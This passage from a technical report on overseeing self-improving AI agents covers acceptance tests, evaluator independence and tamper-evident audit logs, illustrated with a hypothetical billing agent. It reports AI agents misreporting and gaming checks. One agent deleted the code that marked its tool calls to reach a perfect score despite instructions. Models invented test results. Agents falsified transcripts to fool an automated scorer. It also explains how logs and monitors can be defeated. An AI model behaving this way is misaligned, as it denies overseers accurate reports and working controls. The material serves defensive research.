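| The command could not run in this set-up | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
| The result was inconclusive | 2 |
| The command ran and had an effect | 5 |
| Total | 94 |

Only the first two rows, which total 61 commands, show the enforcement working. The agent's own refusals depended on the model, and the 11 commands that had no effect still ran.

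Three of the five effective commands deleted files inside the agent's workspace. The agent's own temporary files made the result of another unclear. The remaining command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, with no sign of a refusal. The sandbox blocked the agent from writing anywhere outside its workspace, but it blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the volume that held the workspace. Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocked the agent from writing to a file would also block it from deleting the file.

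Jing had also built a simulation of the sandbox. It predicted that five commands would have an effect, but five others did instead. A firm that compared only the totals would have trusted the simulation and protected the wrong files.

The sandbox was still useful. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands that it had blocked ran when Jing removed it, and removing it caused no command to be blocked. Removing it was also risky, because in a first attempt two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

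A mismatch between the written and effective rules can also block legitimate work. By Jing's corrected estimate, 6 of 54 ordinary tasks passed the policy gate but would have failed at the sandbox, because the two used different lists of folders. A user would see an approved task fail for no obvious reason and might be tempted to switch the sandbox off.

The billing firm can look for such gaps with a test account. It could send payments of 20, 21 and 150 units by every route, along with five copies of the same refund, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the enforcement software. It should check the payments in the provider's records against the rule, because the monitor's log would show a payment of 2,000 units as 2.

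## The acceptance test and the evaluator's independence

The provider's records are useful for testing the billing firm's payment limit because the agent doesn't write them. An evaluator that decides on promotion also needs evidence that the agent doesn't write. The Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment went wrong because the agent controlled some of the evidence.

The model in that experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one transcript it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the system to evolve agents that did this less often. The harness added special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. The checking code looked for those markers in the model's own text, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn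 up to two points on each, one for avoiding invented tool use and one for using tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 without gaming the score. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checking code then had nothing to detect, even though the model could still invent results.

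Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible, but they give no rates. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the agent could still edit the program that produced the evidence. A process outside the agent's code could have recorded the tool calls instead.

### How often agents tamper with their evaluation

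Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar problems in the published records of five systems. They use "harness tampering" for a change that makes an agent look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule the improvement process relies on. They classify each case by the stage where it occurs (running a version, evaluating it, selecting it, recording results, or passing material to later rounds) and by which of seven obligations it breaks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

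| Obligation | What must hold | A breach in the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what it claims to measure | "Refund accuracy" counts only refunds that the provider confirms at once |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The report gives a perfect score although some tests failed |
| Procedural integrity | Each calculation or decision follows the set procedure | The harness repeats a failed test when the rules allow one attempt |
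| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The candidate reads cases reserved for the evaluator |
| Protected files and state | Protected items keep their identity and contents | The candidate alters a stored test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | The report credits the candidate with the live version's results |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The final score omits the cases with late confirmations |

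An auditor assigns these labels by comparing the code before and after a change, regardless of intent or whether the change raised the score. A programming error can therefore count as tampering.

Real changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first built a test for auditors. They took recorded changes from three systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits. The two edits in each pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because GPT 5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising its style.

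The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, judged correctly 90.4% of the time when asked about a specified edit. Finding the edits in a whole change was harder. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of the cost. A small model trained for the job found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, which would make it nearly useless on its own.

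Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the real runs.

| System | What it changes | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown, because the records lack ancestry |
| AFlow | Workflows for calling a model | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
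| HyperAgents | An agent and the code that improves it | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |

The kinds of finding also differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation. In ADAS, 42% concerned how the system ran its agents, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned records. A check that protects only the scoring code would therefore miss much of what the auditor flagged.

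These rates are uncertain because they come from one model's judgements. The 6.3% false-alarm rate applies to each harmless edit, and one round can contain many edits. If a round had ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. But Luna missed about a quarter of the harmful edits. Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The audit gives good reason to think that tampering occurs in several kinds of system, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

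In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some faults from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. An owner who audits only a candidate's latest edit would miss these inherited faults, so the first audit before real use should cover the whole harness.

### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can also make its evaluation worthless without tampering, if it misunderstands the task. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using seven language models and five Atari games. Each model wrote a program to play a game, along with tests for the program, and could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured real performance separately, under conditions hidden from the model, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous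 action.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than a program that moved at random. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, for example, passed all of the model's tests but scored zero points in the real evaluation, where random play averages about 68. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it while their tests continued to pass.

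Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance test that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse than the live version, and β the chance of accepting one that is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference between the two kinds of candidate in the probability of any observable result. Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes its own tests, which 95% of sound candidates and 90% of worse ones do. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. Accepting every candidate that passes gives exactly that total, because it rejects 5% of the sound candidates and accepts 90% of the worse ones. A different passing mark can't help, because the evidence barely separates the two groups.

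### SEAL: a hidden comparison with a one-bit answer

Guo and colleagues' remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), adds evidence from outside the agent's control. One round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a candidate and a new set of its own tests. It can still use these tests to find bugs.
2. The harness rejects the candidate if it fails basic validity checks.
3. The harness runs the live version and the candidate on hidden instances, which the agent did not write and cannot see. It repeats each instance because results vary.
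4. It averages each version's scores.
5. It accepts the candidate unless its average is clearly lower. After a rejection, it keeps the previous version and the previous tests.
6. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

With *n* hidden instances and *m* repeats of each, the score of version π is

A(π) = (1 / nm) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(π),

where sᵢⱼ is the score on repeat *j* of instance *i*. If *b* is the live version's score and *c* is the candidate's, the harness accepts when

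c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|).

δ is a fixed allowance, and ρ is an allowance set as a fraction of the live version's score, b. They prevent small random differences from causing a rejection. Suppose the billing firm runs 20 hidden refund cases three times each, scores each run as 1 or 0, and sets δ at 0.02 and ρ at 5%. The live version succeeds in 54 of 60 runs, so b = 0.90 and the allowance is ρb = 0.045. The candidate must score at least 0.855, which requires 52 successes.

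The allowed losses can add up because the harness compares each candidate with the version before it. If ten successive candidates each lost 5%, the score could fall from 0.90 to 0.54 without a rejection. The firm could prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum score.

An average can also hide rare but serious faults. A candidate that handled 59 runs correctly but paid one customer five times in another would pass easily. The firm should add a separate rule that rejects any candidate that makes even one unauthorised payment.

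The one-bit answer limits how much the agent can learn about the hidden cases. Ten rounds of "accept" or "reject" can produce at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) different sequences, so they convey no more than 10 bits. If the harness instead reported how many of the 60 runs succeeded, each answer could take 61 values and convey up to about 5.9 bits (log₂ 61), so ten rounds could reveal up to about 59 bits. A score would also be easier to exploit, because the agent could change one setting at a time and keep whatever raised it, even if the change helped only on those 20 cases. A one-bit answer doesn't reveal a slight rise unless it changes the verdict, though an agent with unlimited rounds could still learn a good deal.

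The table shows average final scores for the game Breakout, with three runs in each completed set-up. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. The second column gives the scores for a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the previous version after a rejection.

| Model | No protection | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
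| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL had the highest average score for every model, with one tie. Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests worked much less well, and four of the six models scored lower with that rule than with no protection. In 12 comparisons on three other games, SEAL did better than no protection in nine, equally well in two and slightly worse in one.

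Scores vary a lot between runs. Doubao's average of 35.1 has a half-range of 26, so its apparent loss from revealing the scores may be partly chance. The set-ups in the table also differed in how many candidates they tried. In a smaller comparison of four models that equalised this number, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the gate that used the agent's own tests and 15.4 with SEAL. That gate had no hidden test but still gave about four-fifths of SEAL's improvement over no protection. Keeping the previous version after a rejection may therefore matter more than keeping the test secret, at least in this game.

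A hidden test can also rank versions in the wrong order. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a candidate that raised the score on its hidden instances from 12.7 to 14.2, while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so it kept a version that was worse than an earlier one.

### Many candidates and one test

Even an honest and well-hidden test will accept bad candidates if it judges enough of them. Suppose an agent proposes 20 useless changes, and the test accepts a useless change 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

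1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%.

This is selection error. The owner sees one candidate with a convincing result and may forget the 19 that failed. To keep the overall chance of a false acceptance below 5%, the owner could allow each candidate a false-acceptance rate of only 0.25%, since 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The stricter standard needs more test runs and will reject more useful candidates.

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested an improvement loop with a much looser standard. The agent answered questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval-S benchmark. The loop sorted the agent's failures by probable cause and had a language model write a repair, usually an addition to the agent's prompt. The repair had to pass a code check, a trial run in a sandbox and a test on the 50 questions used for the search. The loop then tested it on 100 held-out questions that had not been used to write repairs. Every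 result and decision was stored in an event log.

Nakajima repeated the experiment on five random splits of the questions, each identified by the seed number that generated it.

| Split | Held-out accuracy before | Held-out accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Changes promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Seed 11 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
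| Seed 23 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Seed 5 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Seed 101 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Accuracy rose in all five splits, but only the result for seed 5 is statistically significant after a correction for running five tests. The splits also draw on the same 500 questions, so they are not independent experiments.

Of the 44 candidates Regimes produced, one failed the code check, 27 failed on the 50 search questions, and only two of the remaining 16 failed on the held-out questions. Regimes promoted the other 14. The held-out questions are still valuable as a measurement. In one earlier run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the search questions but by only 4 on the held-out ones.

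Regimes used a loose standard, promoting any candidate that didn't lower held-out accuracy, even though accuracy could vary by 2 to 4 points when nothing had changed. If that variation is symmetrical, a useless candidate passes at least half the time, and the chance of accepting at least one of five useless candidates is about 97%. In the seed 101 run, the third of five successive prompt changes showed a gain of 9 points. The loop then promoted two more, which showed gains of 0 and 1, and finished with almost no overall gain. Nakajima proposes a higher threshold and a rule to stop when the gains level off.

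The seed 101 run also used the same 100 questions before each of its six promotions. Later changes built on earlier ones that had done well on those questions, so the questions gradually became part of the search. Nakajima suggests evaluating the finished agent on a third set that was not used in any decision. The billing firm could reserve some refund cases for a single test just before promotion, and replace them afterwards.

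### A guarantee for a series of updates

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop MOSS, ask how strong the evidence must be before an owner can expect a candidate to improve overall performance. A repair like MOSS's can fix the failures that prompted it while making the agent fail at tasks it used to complete.

Let *Z* be the live version's failure rate. *L* is the candidate's gain on tasks where the live version fails, measured as a contribution to the overall average. *D* is the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks where the live version succeeds. In the worst case every such change is a loss, so

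overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose the billing agent fails on 20% of refunds and a candidate changes performance on the other 80% by an average of 0.05. The possible loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so *L* must exceed 0.04. The candidate has to recover more than a fifth of the failed refunds to be sure of an overall gain.

The owner has only estimates of these quantities. The "Two-Gate" rule therefore requires the estimate of *L* to reach a threshold τ and the estimate of *D* to stay within a limit δ. It also requires

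τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where Ẑ is the estimated failure rate and each ε is the margin of error for one estimate. If all three margins are 0.01 in the billing example, τ must exceed 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.06, or about 0.059. The candidate now has to recover almost 30% of the failed refunds.

If the margins hold with high probability, the chance that a round adopts a candidate that brings no improvement is at most some small β. Over a series of updates, the chance of ever adopting such a candidate is at most the sum of the βs, even when later candidates depend on earlier ones. An owner can therefore divide a total allowance for this error among the planned updates, as with the 20 candidates above. The comparison data must be fresh after each promotion.

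Such caution requires more test runs as the agent improves. Let *u* be the distance between the agent's average score and the maximum. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any procedure with these protections needs at least Z / (10u) runs of the candidate in expectation. With *Z* fixed, halving *u* doubles this minimum. The sample sizes their own procedure needs grow faster, roughly with 1/u².

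In the paper's experiment on data-science programming tasks, about a third of 288 candidates met the improvement target on separate audit tasks, but the validation test approved only two. Further runs of one rejected candidate supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the audit tasks, which its original 48 validation tasks were too few to establish. The experiment's target was also weaker than the theory's condition. It allowed an average change of 0.50 on tasks that already worked in return for a contribution of 0.05 from failed ones, which guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of the time.

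The theorem's guarantee concerns average reward. If the evaluator rewards a candidate for completing slow refunds but doesn't penalize it for sending extra money, the theorem may correctly predict a higher score for the faulty payment tool.

### Evaluators that evolve

So far the evaluator has stayed fixed while the agent changed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that a fixed evaluator holds agents back. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. Fixed tests can also become too easy, or agents may learn to exploit them. The paper's system therefore improves evaluators and agents together.

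The system divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and scores every agent that needs evaluating. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers to that evaluator and tests them on an anchor, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. The anchor contains real decisions to accept or reject papers when the evaluators review papers, and marks given by people when they grade mathematical proofs. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it scores better on the anchor. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

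To avoid promoting a challenger after a few lucky results, the system uses a cautious estimate of the challenger's success rate. This estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* is the number of successes and *F* is the number of failures. An 80% success rate gives an estimate of about 0.53 after 10 trials and about 0.73 after 100.

Iacob and colleagues also bound the damage from a mistaken replacement. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true score Q on the anchor, and the system picks the highest estimate, then

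Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse on the anchor. This bound doesn't cover cases unlike those in the anchor.

The results are good where an independent measure exists. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the best agent from a search with an evolving evaluator solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The evolving evaluator reviewed code, and the tasks' own tests still counted. An evolved proof grader also agreed with human marks more often than the fixed alternatives did.

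The results for paper writing are less clear. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those from the comparison writer. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the evolved writer ranged from 5% to 86%. One panel member came from the evolving system itself, and no human reviewer saw the papers. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that the papers were good.

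Evolution did correct one bias, which was favoring AI-written papers. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The evolving system also rewarded each new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and matched the real decisions 80% of the time. It was less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer, so the owner has to decide whether the bias or the lost accuracy matters more.

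This design follows the rule that a candidate must not control its evaluator, because the agents cannot edit the scoring and orchestration code, and the anchor is fixed. The agents can write a new evaluator but cannot decide whether it is used. A weakness is that agents and evaluators share code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code changes affected parts that both the programmer and the reviewer used. A single mistake in shared code could make the programmer produce a fault and the reviewer overlook it. An owner would be safer using evolving evaluators to search for candidates and a separate, hidden test to decide promotion. Iacob and colleagues similarly measure final results on data that the search never uses.

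### Proof checkers and model judges

An anchor is no more reliable than its source of correct answers, and these sources differ in what they can assess and how they fail.

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | That the code has an exactly stated property, under stated assumptions | The property may be the wrong one, and many useful goals are hard to state exactly |
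| Hidden tests | That the candidate behaved correctly in the cases tried | Rare or unexpected cases may be missing |
| Human decisions | Whether people judged an output acceptable | People are slow, disagree and make mistakes |
| Model judge | A cheap opinion on almost any output | It has biases, and the output may manipulate it |

A proof checker is the hardest of these to fool, because a confident explanation cannot make an invalid proof valid. But few changes to an agent can be fully proved beneficial, as the original Gödel machine required. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that a new testing tool might help one model and confuse another. Narrower properties are more realistic to prove. The billing firm might prove that its refund procedure never issues a second payment with the same identity, assuming that the provider handles identities correctly. As with L3M's theorems, the owner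 would have to keep the statement of that property and the checker outside the candidate's reach. The firm could not prove in the same way that the agent will give customers sensible answers.

A model judge can assess the sensible answers, but its marks may depend on style. Nakajima raises this doubt about Regimes, where a language model marked the answers. The promoted prompts told the agent to trust the evidence and avoid saying it could not find an answer. If the judge gave direct answers higher marks, some of the apparent corrections may have been changes in tone. It would help to have people mark a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer.

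For the billing agent, the firm could require a proof that the candidate follows the rule against duplicate payments, and use hidden tests for ordinary refunds. A model judge could read the candidate's code and replies to customers. The judge could block the candidate's promotion or refer it to a person, but not approve it. A misleading comment in the code might then cause the judge to miss a fault, but it couldn't get the candidate past a failed test.

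## The audit trail and where it is kept

Even a careful acceptance test can miss a rare fault. If the billing firm promotes its candidate and a customer later reports a repeated refund, the owner has to use the audit trail to work out what happened. The trail needs four properties for this, and a method that secures one may not help secure the others.

| Property | How it could fail at the billing firm | What helps |
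|---|---|---|
| Complete | The new payment tool pays a refund without calling the logging routine | Recording at a point that every payment must pass |
| Truthful when written | The tool records one refund of 15 units although it sent five | Recording outside the agent, and comparing the entry with the provider's records |
| Unaltered afterwards | Someone changes "150" to "15" in an old entry | Hash chains, signatures and outside copies |
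| Readable by someone independent | Only the people who run the agent can open the log | Access for an outside auditor |

Completeness is easy to overlook because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included times. An auditor could not tell from such logs whether a clerk had approved a payment before the agent made it.

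To test how much the choice of entries matters, they wrote software that makes an entry whenever information moves between the model's input, the agent's memory, its history and the outside world. They planted faults in 120 runs. A program working back through these entries found the exact step that caused the fault in 118 runs, but in only 20 when it had a log of tool calls alone. The software was designed to record the kinds of faults they planted, so the gap would probably be smaller in real use. Still, a log of tool calls is not enough to explain a fault that began when the agent shortened its notes and dropped one of the owner's rules. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte.

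### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to old entries detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where e(i) is entry *i*, H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the billing log has five entries:

1. The owner sets the approval limit at 20 units.
2. The agent refunds 15 units.
3. The agent refunds 150 units without approval.
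4. A clerk approves a refund of 40 units.
5. The agent refunds 40 units.

If someone changes "150" to "15" in entry 3, the stored h(3) no longer matches the entry. Each later value depends on the one before it, so the correct h(4) and h(5) change too. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at entry 3.

This works against a person who can edit the entries but not the stored hashes. An intruder who controls the whole store can recalculate h(3), h(4) and h(5) and overwrite the old values, which makes the forged chain consistent. The intruder could also delete the last three entries and leave a valid chain of two.

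The owner can detect both changes by keeping the original h(5) on a separate computer. That one value is enough to check all five entries, and it would work just as well for five million. It can show that someone has changed the log, but it cannot restore the original text or reveal a payment that nobody recorded.

### Anchors, keys and append-only storage

Anchoring means copying the latest hash to a place that the log's keeper cannot alter. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last anchor without detection. If the billing firm writes ten entries a minute, that is up to 600 entries when it anchors once an hour and up to ten when it anchors every minute.

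Large logs often use a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, just as it changes the last value of a hash chain. To prove that a log of 1,000 entries contains a particular one, the keeper needs to supply only about ten other hashes, so an auditor could confirm one customer's refund without seeing anyone else's.

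Certificate Transparency, an internet standard published in 2013, uses this method for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. It lets people outside a certificate authority detect certificates that the authority should not have issued. Dobrin and Chmiel name it as the precursor of their safety kernel's log.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed an exact set of bytes. If the logging program holds the only key, an intruder who takes over the program can sign false entries, including replacements for old ones. Cryptographers have had a partial remedy since the 1990s. The program marks an entry using a secret key, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and deletes the old key. An intruder who steals the current key cannot compute earlier ones, so cannot replace older entries undetected by an auditor, who can check every mark using the first key.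 The intruder can still forge new entries. Keeping a second signing key away from the program adds protection because the intruder then has to break into two places.

Append-only permission is simpler: it lets a program add entries but not change or delete them. It would have prevented one of the accidents in the careless test, where the new payment tool overwrote the old log at startup. But the storage system enforces the permission, so an administrator of that system may be able to remove it. The log is safer in an account that the agent's operators do not control. Someone could alter OurArk's records without leaving a trace, so OurArk would benefit from any of these measures.

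A log that nobody can edit creates a privacy problem if it contains customers' details. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which an outsider cannot check against a list of guesses without the secret key. The full text goes into a separate store with restricted access. This protects customers, but an independent auditor also needs access to the second store.

### A second signature and an outside ledger

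Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel adds an entry to an append-only log for every action it allows. The kernel signs each entry with its own key, and the operator signs the chain with a different key, which the operator can keep on separate hardware. The kernel receives only the public half of the operator's key, which can check signatures but not make them.

Suppose an intruder takes over the kernel and makes it allow every request. All the checkpoints in front of it would then let through a 150-unit payment without approval. The intruder could sign the entry with the kernel's key but not with the operator's. An auditor could also apply the written policy to the recorded request and find that the kernel should have refused it. This check works only if the entry describes the request accurately. If the intruder records the payment as 15 units, the decision looks correct.

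The protection from the second signature also depends on what the operator checks before signing. If a program automatically signs whatever the kernel sends, a false entry will carry both signatures. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their design cannot stop a dishonest operator from signing a malicious policy, although outsiders with the public key can detect it. Their scheme for requiring several people to sign is only a prototype.

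In Dobrin and Chmiel's tests, deleting an entry invalidated an earlier proof that the log contained it, and deleting the newest entries changed the root. Detecting these deletions requires someone outside to have kept the earlier proof or root. An attacker with one stolen key could not forge a signed root that an outside checker would accept. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the Merkle tree code but have not proved it correct.

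The log they describe covers allowed actions, but for a self-modifying agent, refused requests matter too. A candidate that asks 50 times to edit the approval rule and is refused each time has done no damage, but the owner would want to know about the requests before promoting it.

Airlock, the system that puts the broker in a separate virtual machine, relies on an outside store for its audit trail. Abdollahi and colleagues added a program to the broker's machine that records the policies in force, decisions about files, connections the agent opens, and connections that actually leave the machine. The two connection records let an auditor compare what the agent requested with what the broker did.

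The program chains its log entries and, by default, groups them every two seconds. It sends each group's Merkle root to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It also sends up to 8 KiB of entries per group and a count of any that do not fit. When nothing happens, the program still writes an entry every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

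A new encrypted web connection waits until the outside ledger has stored its entry, because nobody can undo the connection afterwards. File reads and writes do not wait. The delay averaged 259 milliseconds per connection, and the average task opened 14.6 connections, which added 3.8 seconds. Whole tasks took 95.0 seconds on average instead of 91.4, a 4% delay that an owner could reasonably accept for an agent that handles money.

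The table shows how much of the broker's history survives if an intruder takes over its machine, compared with how much of a safety kernel's history survives if the kernel is captured.

| | Safety kernel | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder still lacks | The operator's signing key | The power to change entries in the outside ledger |
| What an auditor can detect | Deleted entries, missing signatures, and decisions that contradict the policy | Changed or deleted entries from before the last anchor |
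| What may be lost for good | Deleted entries that nobody had copied elsewhere | File accesses and unencrypted requests from the last few seconds, and entries that did not fit in the ledger |
| What happens to later entries | The intruder can make them false, but cannot add the operator's signature | They carry no guarantee |
| What the log leaves out | Refused actions | The contents of requests, and incoming traffic |

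Airlock's entries also identify the software that wrote them. The processor measures the broker's software when the machine starts, and the logging program puts a signed report of that measurement at the head of the chain. An auditor can then check whether the expected software started, but not whether an intruder later compromised it.

Neither design is enough for the billing agent. Airlock records a connection's opening, closing and destination. If the payment tool sent all five refunds over one open connection, the log could show a single visit to an approved provider. The firm would need its broker to record each refund as well.

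### False entries in an intact log

A log entry can already be false when it is recorded. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk and colleagues obtained about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They report that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsifications by the agents. The agents had found a way to run one command while a different one appeared in the transcript.

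At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wherever the investigators found a stated motive, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read the transcripts. By 13 July, the end of the period investigated, the agents had found no way to edit earlier entries.

The 7% figure comes from agents that had used the unauthorised message board and were working on tasks that required them to exploit software, so it is not an estimate for agents in general. The investigators may also have missed some false entries or misjudged others, because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and describe those agents as often unreliable.

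The finding shows that protecting old entries is not enough. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that protected storage cannot show that a recorded action matches the action the computer carried out. If OpenAI had anchored each entry as soon as it arrived, the substituted commands would still have been in the transcripts, and every hash would have matched. In the billing example, a candidate could record "refund 15 units" in its transcript while sending a request for 150, and a hash chain would preserve the false entry.

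The agents made little effort to change their written reasoning, although it was in the same transcripts and often described their plans openly. The investigators could therefore compare it with the recorded commands. An owner should not count on being able to do this, since an agent that expected people to read its reasoning might write it differently.

The investigation also shows that independent readers need more than permission to open a file. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises. It later invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. Even then, a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing, and the investigators had to reconstruct message times.

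### Recording events where they take effect

To guard against false entries, the program that makes a change should record it. For example, the program that pays a refund should record the payment, and the program that installs a new version should record the promotion. The agent's own account is still worth keeping, because a disagreement between it and these records is evidence of a fault.

In the careless test of the billing agent, the firm might have three records of the same refund. The agent's transcript shows one refund of 15 units, the broker's log shows five requests, and the provider's statement shows five payments totalling 75 units. An auditor who compares the transcript with either of the other records finds the problem at once. If the other two records also showed a single refund, the transcript would probably be right.

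Shah and Kathrotia apply part of this principle by having the harness write the entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They assume that an attacker cannot modify the harness, but a self-modifying agent can, so its owner has to move the recording program out of the part of the harness that the agent can edit. Otherwise a candidate could remove the recording code, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the code that marked its tool calls. The broker's machine and the program that carries out promotions are both suitable places for the recording program.

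Changes to the agent need their own entries in the audit trail. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the full configuration at the start and end of each run, along with every important change in between. Each change's entry would include the old and new values, the requester, the authorisation, the duration and any reversal. In their example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor alone, but comparing the first and last configurations shows that the agent has gained power while its checks have weakened.

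If the agent controls the program that writes this record, it could also leave a change out. Gertler and colleagues therefore want an independent process to periodically compare the actual configuration with the recorded changes. They also want gaps in the numbering to be visible and the owner to list any component that nobody can observe. Their proposal is untested, and existing products supply only part of the information. In an example based on the documentation for a 2025 version of Claude Code, an auditor would have to piece the changes together from session logs, permission events and file comparisons.

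### Rollback and replay

When a new version misbehaves, the owner may roll the agent back to an earlier copy. If the log is part of that copy, the rollback erases the entries that explain why it was needed. OpenAI's staff lost evidence in a similar way when they rebuilt their package server and erased the agents' messages. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the log and the list of active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify and a rollback does not affect.

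The approvals matter as much as the history. Suppose a clerk approves one refund of 150 units. The agent pays it and then crashes, and the owner restores a copy from an hour earlier. In that copy the approval is still unused, so the agent could pay again. If the log stays outside the copy, it continues like this:

1. The clerk approves one refund of 150 units.
2. The broker pays 150 units and marks the approval as used.
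3. The owner restores the agent's state from before the payment.
4. The agent requests the refund again, and the broker refuses.

The rollback adds an entry to the log without removing any. That entry should identify the restored copy and list the outside effects that the rollback did not reverse, such as the payment.

Some systems go further and calculate the agent's whole state from its log. Programmers call this event sourcing. A bank can work in the same way, by storing every deposit and withdrawal and adding them up whenever it needs the balance. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, applies the idea in a system called ActiveGraph. If S(i) is the agent's state after event *i*, then

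S(i) = f(S(i−1), e(i)),

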